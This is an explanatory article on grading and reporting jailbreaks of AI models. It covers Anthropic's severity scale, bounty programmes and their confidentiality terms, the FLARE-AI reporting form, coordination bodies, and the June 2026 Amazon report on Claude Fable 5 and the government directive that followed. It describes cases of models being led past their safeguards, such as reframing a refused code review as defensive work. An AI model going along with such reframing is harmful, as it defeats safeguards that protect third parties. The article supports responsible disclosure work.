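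If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, graders add the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. The remaining levels are CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. In Mitchell's examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

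Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. For example, if every point tripled it, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on two axes would be nine times as dangerous. If the scores were multiplied instead, zero gain would make the result zero, and the rule that stops the scoring when there is no gain has the same effect. Without that rule, a useless prompt could get a fairly high total because it was famous and easy to use.

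Graders may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output severe enough to demand a response, a jailbreak with no foreseeable fix, and one that becomes materially worse when combined with other known flaws. The first is needed because adding up points can understate severity. If a jailbreak revealed one catastrophic flaw in widely used software, but worked only once and took great skill, nearly all its points would come from capability gain, and its total could look modest despite the emergency.

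The ban on lowering the level also stops a company that grades a jailbreak of its own model from calculating a high level and then reducing it. But the rule gives the least protection on capability gain, the axis that requires the most judgement. The company can still give a low score there, and if that score is zero, the rest of the calculation never happens.

The discoverability axis could also penalise careful reporters. A technique scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the maximum if the reporter publishes it. That is a sensible way to measure immediate danger but a poor way to recognise good work. If developers ever based rewards on the scale, they would need to correct for this.

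### How Log4Shell falls to level 0

Anthropic grades three versions of an example in which a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. In these two, the capability gain is therefore above zero, and the graders also score how broadly the jailbreak works, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily an attacker could discover it.

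The third version is set in the present, when scanners also detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is, even though the model did essentially the same thing as before.

A severity level should always come with a date, because models improve so quickly that a jailbreak which gave real uplift in June might give much less by December. A developer that took six months to grade a report could arrive at a lower level without having fixed anything. The fairest date is the day the jailbreak first worked, with a second grade for current risk if that has changed.

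The baseline also depends on other companies' models. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's poorly protected model, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what they can already do. This describes the added danger correctly, but it means one developer's weak safeguards can make another's failures look less severe.

### Why low uplift doesn't settle the claim

Developers have good reasons to care about uplift. If every answer that looked forbidden counted as an emergency, they would have to block much ordinary security work, and governments might restrict a model for repeating information already in textbooks. Uplift is probably the most important thing for a government to know when deciding how urgently to respond.

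A jailbreak can contradict a safety claim even if its severity is low. Suppose a developer says its classifier blocks requests for ransomware, and a tester gets the model to write some that anyone could copy from an old website. The jailbreak would be CJS-0 because the uplift is close to zero, but the classifier has still failed to do what the developer said it would.

For some requests, though, the claim itself depends on uplift. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to let users find software flaws that other models can also find, so showing that other models can find a flaw fully answers an accusation that Fable 5 helped find it. Anthropic makes no such exception for prohibited uses such as ransomware.

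Developers put careful testers at a disadvantage if they accept only high-uplift outputs as proof that a safeguard fails. A responsible tester will choose the least dangerous request that the safeguard is supposed to block. The developer can then reply that the output was harmless, and the tester can rebut this only by getting the model to produce a more dangerous one.

The developer can fairly reply that a method that gets a mild answer through may fail with a dangerous one, because an output classifier examines the content and should recognise dangerous content more easily. One mild success therefore doesn't show whether the method would work on dangerous requests. The developer is in a much better position to find out, since it can test those requests in private, and it should do so before calling the finding harmless.

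Testers and developers would avoid much of this argument if they always reported separately how dangerous the output is and whether the claim is accurate. In the ransomware example, they would write that the uplift was negligible and that the claim was false.

### Developers as judges of their own models

The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic asks for those that reveal substantial harmful information "based on our sole criteria and discretion". The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are under an internal rubric.

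Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this arrangement is unreliable. Rubrics are often secret and differ between companies, so one developer may barely react to a jailbreak that another would put in its top category. Developers also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks, which gives them a reason to grade successful attacks leniently. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that they dispute the severity of what it reports.

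The incentive is obvious, but there is less evidence of how often it changes a grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on their own experience and on published programme rules, not on a sample of independently regraded findings. They also work in the field that would gain from more outside grading. Anthropic had graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, which could reflect lenient grading or good safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the reports.

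A similar problem affects the capability tests that developers use to judge uplift. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, estimates that in one comparison the scientists had two to ten times the model's resources. The model was allowed a million tokens, worth about $50, which the reviewers estimate is less than half an hour of a scientist's pay. If a larger allowance would have improved the model's score, the test understated what the model could do, and a judgement of low uplift based on it could be wrong. The reviewers also criticise the lack of a third-party risk assessment.

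Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a submission meets them. Ideally, someone who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and the case would appear in published statistics. Regularly overruling experts would therefore damage a company's reputation. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a third-party organisation to do the grading.

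The appeal is the most valuable part, because the developer still does the scoring even when the rubric is public. Anthropic has already asked for at least one outside opinion. According to Willison, it showed the White House's report on the Amazon jailbreak to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who was not paid and judged the prompts to be defensive. But Anthropic chose the expert and decided when to consult her, whereas the person who reported a jailbreak could start an appeal.

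Recording several grades side by side would be even simpler. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists separate fields for the severity ratings that Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer give to flaws Claude finds, where those ratings exist. Developers could likewise record grades for jailbreaks from the reporter, the company and an outside specialist. Large disagreements would show where the rubric was unclear or a grader was biased.

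Public rubrics can also differ in what they measure. 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that got the same familiar information from every major model could score high on that scale and still be rated CJS-0.

Resilient Cyber's author supports a common scale but doubts that people will trust one owned by the companies whose models it rates. The author would prefer that an independent body own it, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that project and so isn't neutral, but the concern about ownership is reasonable.

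The article also warns against relying too much on a single score. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal deadlines for fixing flaws, because a score alone doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Anthropic's four axes likewise leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

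The industry has since moved towards common standards, but mostly under its own control. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the idea as self-regulation, modelled on the US body that oversees brokers. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three companies, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. A common scale could make grades more consistent between companies, but there will still be a conflict of interest if each company grades its own models.

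Outsiders can use a published scale without waiting for an independent grader. They can score their own finding on each axis, give the evidence for each score and state the date of the baseline. If the developer then assigns a lower level, it should have to say which score it disputes and why.

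## Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

A tester who has found a jailbreak and judged its severity should normally tell the developer first, because the developer can change the safeguards. The developer's staff will need to reproduce the failure, which is harder with AI models than with ordinary software. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes what Google learned from over 140 reports about its generative AI products, about one in six of which led product teams to make changes. Google sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, a model's tuning changes over time, and the same input doesn't always produce the same answer. When staff can't reproduce a failure, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure only happens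 about once in a hundred tries.

### What goes into a flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard template for reporting flaws in AI systems, based on the reports that security researchers write about software. As Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the tester identifies the system, gives the times of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues point out that a developer needs different information if the flaw has already harmed someone or if an attacker is involved.

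In the "system" field, the tester should give the model's name and all the settings recorded during the test. A tester who is checking a safety claim can quote it, with its date, in the field for violated policies. Under impact, the tester should give the severity and the evidence for it, and say separately whether the claim was false.

Longpre and Appel also recommend that reports of flaws in a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. This solves much of Google's problem, because the developer's staff can work out how many tries they need to reproduce it. Nine tries are usually enough for a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, but one that works 1% of the time may take about 300.

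Testers should also list any other systems they know to be affected. Longpre and Appel warn that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, and many products run on another company's model. Testers can write "not tested" for other products, since trying the jailbreak on each one could break its terms.

Finally, the tester should propose a publication date so that the developer has a deadline. Security researchers often allow 90 days. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier against the technique Amazon reported in June, so 90 days seems generous for a jailbreak of that kind.

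### An invented example

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, sells a homework tutor called Heron 3. Its launch post says that Heron "will not write graded essays for pupils", but a tester finds that it sometimes will. On March 2, 2027, the tester sends this report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Heron 3 on Larkfield's website, pupil account, in English, with web search off. The site shows no version number. |
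| Time | March 1, 2027, 14:10 to 16:45 UTC. Links to the conversations are available on request. |
| Claim | Heron "will not write graded essays for pupils" (launch post, copy saved March 1) |
| Flaw | Heron writes a complete essay that a pupil could hand in. |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new conversation and send the four messages in the attached file, in order. Any essay question will do. |
| Frequency | The method worked in 6 of 20 new conversations, each with a different question. Heron refused all 20 questions when asked plainly. |
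| Impact | Low. Other chatbots write essays on request, so a pupil gains almost nothing. The claim is still false. |
| Other systems | Not tested. School apps that run on Heron 3 may have the same flaw. |
| Disclosure | I plan to publish on May 31, 2027, or earlier if you fix the flaw. I have not shared the method with anyone else. |

The 20 refusals are the control, showing that the method got past a working safeguard. The method worked in 30% of the 20 conversations that used it, but with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be as low as 15%. Larkfield's staff should therefore try about 20 times before deciding that they can't reproduce the flaw.

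### What to redact and how to send it

The developer needs the full jailbreak method, since its staff can't test a fix against a vague description. It rarely needs the dangerous part of the output. If a model has given instructions for a weapon, the tester should black out the quantities, materials and critical steps, leaving enough for a specialist to see that the answer was detailed. If the tester used the developer's API, the developer should be able to use the request IDs to find the original output in its logs, so the tester may not have to send it.

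Ordinary email is a poor way to send a working jailbreak, because many people may be able to read a shared inbox. A private report form on a bounty platform is usually better. Someone reporting by email can first name the product, the kind of harm and the apparent severity, and ask for a secure way to send the rest. Sharing a link to a conversation is also risky, because anyone who gets the link may be able to read the method.

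The tester should remove passwords and other people's personal data from the evidence. One encrypted copy of the original is worth keeping until the developer has dealt with the report, unless the content is illegal to possess.

A report should also be short and thoroughly checked. In its rules for security flaws, xAI says it won't consider video-only evidence. Anthropic requires researchers to validate every flaw themselves, and it may close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical.

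### Where developers accept reports

Most developers handle jailbreaks separately from security flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hijacked agents, but left out jailbreaks. It pays for universal jailbreaks in biology through a private programme, which began as a temporary contest and became ongoing in July (OpenAI, 2026). *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs people with concerns about a model's content to the feedback buttons in Google's products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

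SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, listed a separate email address for jailbreaks in a contact file from early 2026. Its current security page, *Trust & Security*, published under the name SpaceXSI, invites reports of security flaws but doesn't say how to report jailbreaks.

The table lists the channels with the date of the terms. Testers should check the current version before they send anything.

| Channel | Scope | Who may submit | Payment | Confidentiality and publication |
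|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA |
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account bans; other flaws case by case | Open programme | Yes | No NDA in the announcement |
| Anthropic, biology (May 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA; consent required even after a fix |
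| Anthropic, cybersecurity (August 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; tester and Anthropic coordinate the date |
| Anthropic, email (May 2026) | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | Anyone | None promised | No specific terms |
| Google, product feedback (October 2025) | Jailbreaks and other problems with content | Any user | None | No specific terms |
| Meta (August 2026) | Jailbreaks excluded | No channel | None | None |
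| SpaceXAI, email (early 2026) | Jailbreaks and other model safety problems | Anyone | None promised | No specific terms |

OpenAI's biology programme accepts only a narrow kind of finding. In the earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could, at its discretion, give a smaller award for a jailbreak that worked on four of the questions. Only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was in scope, so a jailbreak that worked only on ChatGPT's website did not qualify.

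The case-by-case exception in OpenAI's safety bounty may be the best route for other serious jailbreaks of its models. It covers flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A jailbreak that only gets a model to be rude, or to repeat what a search engine would find, doesn't qualify. How often a jailbreak works can also matter, since OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time.

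OpenAI now offers $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in conventional security, more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic reviews applications to its biology programme on a rolling basis. People it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and receive a set of harmful biological questions. They also get free access to a copy of the latest model with the same classifiers as the public version, and they know Anthropic allows the testing. In return, they may say publicly only that the programme exists and that they take part. They need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or anything about the classifiers. Anthropic may use, share and publish what they submit indefinitely.

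The cybersecurity programme has almost opposite terms. Anthropic announced it in July with the draft severity scale, after the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. They call the programme markedly more transparent than usual and want Anthropic to open a similar one for biology.

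Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since Anthropic needed to show the US government that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. That probably explains the timing, but there is also a reason to be more secretive about biology. Defenders can patch a published software flaw much faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. This justifies keeping the questions and answers secret, but not banning people from saying that a jailbreak existed.

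The open programme's lack of payment is harder to defend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. An unpaid programme does little to prevent that. Payment does attract bad reports, though. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty in October, after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic could pay only for the highest severity levels, which would exclude most of the bad reports.

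Testers rejected from the biology programme can still report jailbreaks to an email address that Anthropic lists for this purpose in its policy on security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore exaggerate a little when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to report a biology jailbreak safely. Their complaint is still largely right. Anthropic promises in the policy to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules, but jailbreaks are officially out of scope, so testers can't be sure that either promise applies to them.

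### The argument over confidentiality

Once a working jailbreak is public, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Even after a fix, a small change to the method may get past the new safeguard, or the original may still work on another company's model. A developer that gives testers money, free access and a list of sensitive questions can reasonably expect some discretion in return.

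However, the current NDAs restrict much more than these reasons require. A participant in Anthropic's biology programme could not publish even the sentence "I found a universal jailbreak in June and Anthropic fixed it in July" without permission, although it would be of no use to an attacker. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. So if a developer announced that its bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks, a participant who knew otherwise could not publicly contradict it.

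The agreements may also keep other developers from learning about a jailbreak that works on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither company's terms clearly allow a participant to warn those developers. Under its policy on ordinary security flaws, Anthropic allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organizations and promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". There seems to be little reason to treat a jailbreak that affects several companies differently.

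Strict terms may also drive away skilled testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when it might not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Hacker News forum users who objected that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. These comments give a reason a capable person might stay away, but there are too few of them to show how many people did.

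Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that testers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has passed. They also want NDAs to include exceptions that let testers tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they would like an independent clearinghouse to handle reports. Their changes to the NDAs would pose little security risk to developers, because the prompts and outputs would stay secret. Developers would mainly risk embarrassment, which is a poor reason to silence testers permanently.

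Joining a bounty is voluntary, but testers who dislike the terms have no other reliable way to report. A tester who has already found a jailbreak should read the agreement carefully before signing, because it may cover that finding too. If the same method works on other companies' models, the tester should ask for written permission to warn those companies, or warn them before signing.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

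Google's AI bounty program pays nothing for jailbreaks. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as altering a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In 2024, Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the session of the person who enters them, so their impact on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it's hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, in which case Google could never stop them all.

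The point about impact is reasonable for rude jokes, but not for jailbroken answers about weapons, which put people other than the user at risk. Duplicates are a problem for a paid bounty, but Anthropic's unpaid programme shows that a company can accept reports without solving it. The third reason is probably true, but it only means that a developer can't fix every jailbreak, and the developer would still want to know about the worst ones.

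Google added a better argument in 2025, when Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that its feedback buttons record the context and model version, which its teams need to diagnose a problem and carry out long-term safety training across the whole model. This automatic recording is quite valuable because AI failures are hard to reproduce.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixes needn't take so long, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for Amazon's technique is evidence for this. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The number supports Google's point that a developer can't list them all, but the difference between the models suggests that better safeguards can make them much rarer.

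They also tried Google's feedback tools. With the thumbs-down button, a user can label an answer as offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out whether Google has done anything. A separate form for illegal content states that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools let the user report a bad answer, but not explain the jailbreak that produced it. This is the most convincing part of their reply, because Google could keep the buttons as they are, add a box for describing the method, and acknowledge each report.

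OpenAI once took a position close to Google's. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI said that model safety issues were not individual bugs it could fix directly, and it sent people to a separate form. It now pays for some universal jailbreaks, so the objection can be overcome. But Google is more permissive about publication. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice and pays rewards only if researchers give it time to fix the problem, but it doesn't try to control what they disclose.

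### When the developer doesn't reply

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for model safety. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote ten months later that the only response had been automated.

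They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability in cases of mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position. This doesn't show that xAI ignored the report for legal reasons. An understaffed inbox would produce the same result, and xAI may even have fixed the flaw without saying so. Ignoring the report also leaves a record, since the automated reply is evidence that the company received it.

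Better-known testers have trouble too. Developers listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a finding. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to contact staff they knew personally to get some reports noticed.

A tester who gets no answer should keep the original message and the automated reply, which prove when the developer received the warning. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, which is a reasonable standard for any company. After three business days, the tester can write to the security team or use the company's bounty platform, describing the jailbreak's severity but not the method, and ask who handles jailbreak reports. Someone without contacts could ask a university group or a nonprofit such as FAR.AI to pass the message on.

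The follow-up should repeat the proposed publication date without making threats. Anthropic's rules for security researchers, for example, forbid demanding payment as a condition of disclosure, and a tester who demands it loses the promise of legal protection. It's also worth repeating the mildest version of the test once, if that's lawful, because the developer may have fixed the flaw without replying.

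In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that people either email flaws to a developer and never hear of them again or attack the company on social media, and that neither reliably gets the problem fixed. A developer's silence doesn't make a working jailbreak safer to publish. For a minor flaw like Heron's, the tester can wait for the date in the report. If a jailbreak gives real help with a weapon of mass destruction, three months is too long to wait for a company that hasn't answered, and the tester should take the report to someone else within days.

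## Informing other developers, coordinating bodies and governments

A report to one developer can leave the same jailbreak working on other companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. An attacker needs only one model on which the method still works. The developer that receives the report may not act on it either. It may dispute the severity, as some do with FAR.AI's findings, or never reply, as happened when Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI.

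Researchers had asked Longpre and colleagues several times where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. The answer was often to report it in several places, each with its own form. If a tester wants to tell Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), the research nonprofit MITRE and the CERT Coordination Center, and all six accept the flaw, the tester has to fill in at least 63 required fields by Longpre and colleagues' count, many of them with the same information.

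### How CERT/CC handles a flaw in many products

Software security has had a way to deal with this since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Suppose someone finds a flaw in file-compression code that 40 companies have built into their products. The finder sends one report to CERT/CC, which contacts the companies, helps them coordinate fixes under an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single company owns the flaw in this arrangement, so none can suppress the finding indefinitely.

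Much of this would work for jailbreaks, including the single report, the simultaneous warning and the deadline, but the fix is harder to coordinate. In the compression example, the companies can all install the same corrected code. Two language models that fail against the same jailbreak may share no code, so each developer has to train its own model or classifier, and one may finish weeks before the other. A new classifier may also block most attempts but not all, so the parties may disagree about when the embargo should end.

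Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing a software flaw, which is of little use against customers who have updated. A jailbreak can stay useful to attackers after a fix, so an advisory would have to describe the method only in general terms.

CERT/CC would also have to decide which reports to spend time on when developers disagree about severity. Software companies have long had a common scale for rating severity, but the one for jailbreaks is still new.

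When a developer changes the safeguards on a model it hosts, every user gets the change at once, whereas a software patch protects customers only after they install it. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model could therefore be fairly short. An embargo achieves much less for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### FLARE-AI

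FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues released in mid-2026 so that a tester can write one report and send it to many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve real or synthetic sexual images of children?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on such material.

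The other two answers determine which questions come next. Suppose a tester has found a jailbreak that gets two companies' models to write malware, and nobody has used it yet. The tester answers no, yes and no. The form then includes questions about malicious use, which it would skip for a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election. When the tester names the two models, the form shows links to the policies that the output may violate.

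The form also has fields for details that developers told Longpre and colleagues they need, such as the model's version and how the tester accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and runs inside other companies' products, but most existing forms have only a field for the model's name or a free-text box. FLARE-AI requires only six fields, but reporters can fill in up to 30.

The report is a file that other organisations' software can process automatically. FLARE-AI does not store it by default, so the tester can download it and send it privately. The tester can also have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases, through a direct connection or an official email address. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, so in the malware example it should suggest both developers. It can also pass the report to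 CERT/CC, which could then coordinate the response.

Testers should check the suggested list of recipients, because some incident databases publish what they receive. They should send a working jailbreak only to the affected developers and to a coordinator that needs it, and send everyone else a version that leaves out the method. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about unfixed flaws in one place can attract attackers. Not storing reports centrally reduces this risk, but every recipient still has a copy.

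Longpre and colleagues designed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, consulted between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found before. These researchers had trouble with ambiguous terms and wanted to be able to answer "unknown", and the designers changed the form accordingly.

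This is decent evidence that people can use the form, but it doesn't show that flaws get fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave that for later research, along with whether more people will report flaws and developers will sort the reports faster. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

FLARE-AI also depends on the recipients. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but participation is voluntary, and an automatic email is no more useful than a manual one if nobody reads it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and say it relies on developers choosing to engage. FLARE-AI can still save testers a lot of work, and it makes it harder for one unresponsive company to keep others from learning about a flaw.

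### Sharing between developers and a proposed clearinghouse

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that proposed a severity scale in November, has arranged an agreement among its members to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it routinely to share jailbreaks and the data they use to train safeguards against them. They compare this to carmakers sharing crash data from self-driving vehicles.

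They also ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without these figures, a tester who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume that the others will hear about it. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the group.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle jailbreaks roughly as CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked. Its staff would grade each report on a standard scale, with help from outside specialists where an output looked dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. When the embargo ended, it would help the tester publish, pay them a bounty from money contributed by developers, and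 release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

Notifying developers and the government at the same time and publishing the statistics would be the greatest improvements. A developer would find it harder to ignore a report that its competitors and the government also had, and the public could see from the statistics which companies were slow to respond.

The design has some weaknesses. Developers would pay for the body that grades them, which could make it reluctant to offend the largest contributors. Fixing each company's contribution several years in advance could solve this. Identity checks would exclude people who work under pseudonyms, such as Pliny the Liberator, some of whom are among the most likely to find jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want. These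 problems call for careful design, but none of them seems worse than the current situation, in which a tester has to decide alone whom to tell.

### How Amazon's report reached the US government

In June 2026, a jailbreak report reached the US government without going through a coordinating body. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, began testing Claude Fable 5 soon after its release on June 9. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), they documented a way past the model's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

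On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to people familiar with Amazon.

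Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound less accidental. It says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further and says Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. No public evidence supports this, and Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it understood the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

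Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share details of such discussions. The quoted remark suggests that the government asked for Amazon's opinion, but in both detailed accounts Amazon raised the matter first.

The best public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic showed it to. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but helped when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary defensive task. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

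According to Anthropic, Fable 5 in one case produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions are compatible, because a defender often tests a repair by trying to exploit the flaw again. The same code can show an attacker that an unrepaired system is vulnerable, so the finding sounded routine or alarming depending on the wording.

### The directive of June 12 and the suspension

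On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because of a national security threat, without explaining what the threat was. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

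Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

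Peter Swire, a law and cybersecurity scholar who advised two US presidents, said in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that although the administration used export controls, "their real goal was to block use by everyone". The earlier demand to take the models offline altogether supports his reading.

News reports differ on whether the letter gave a reason. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026) says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. According to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both may be right, since Lutnick could have named a general danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific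 details.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others pointed out that Anthropic's customers use the models remotely without receiving a copy, and that the export rules do not cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

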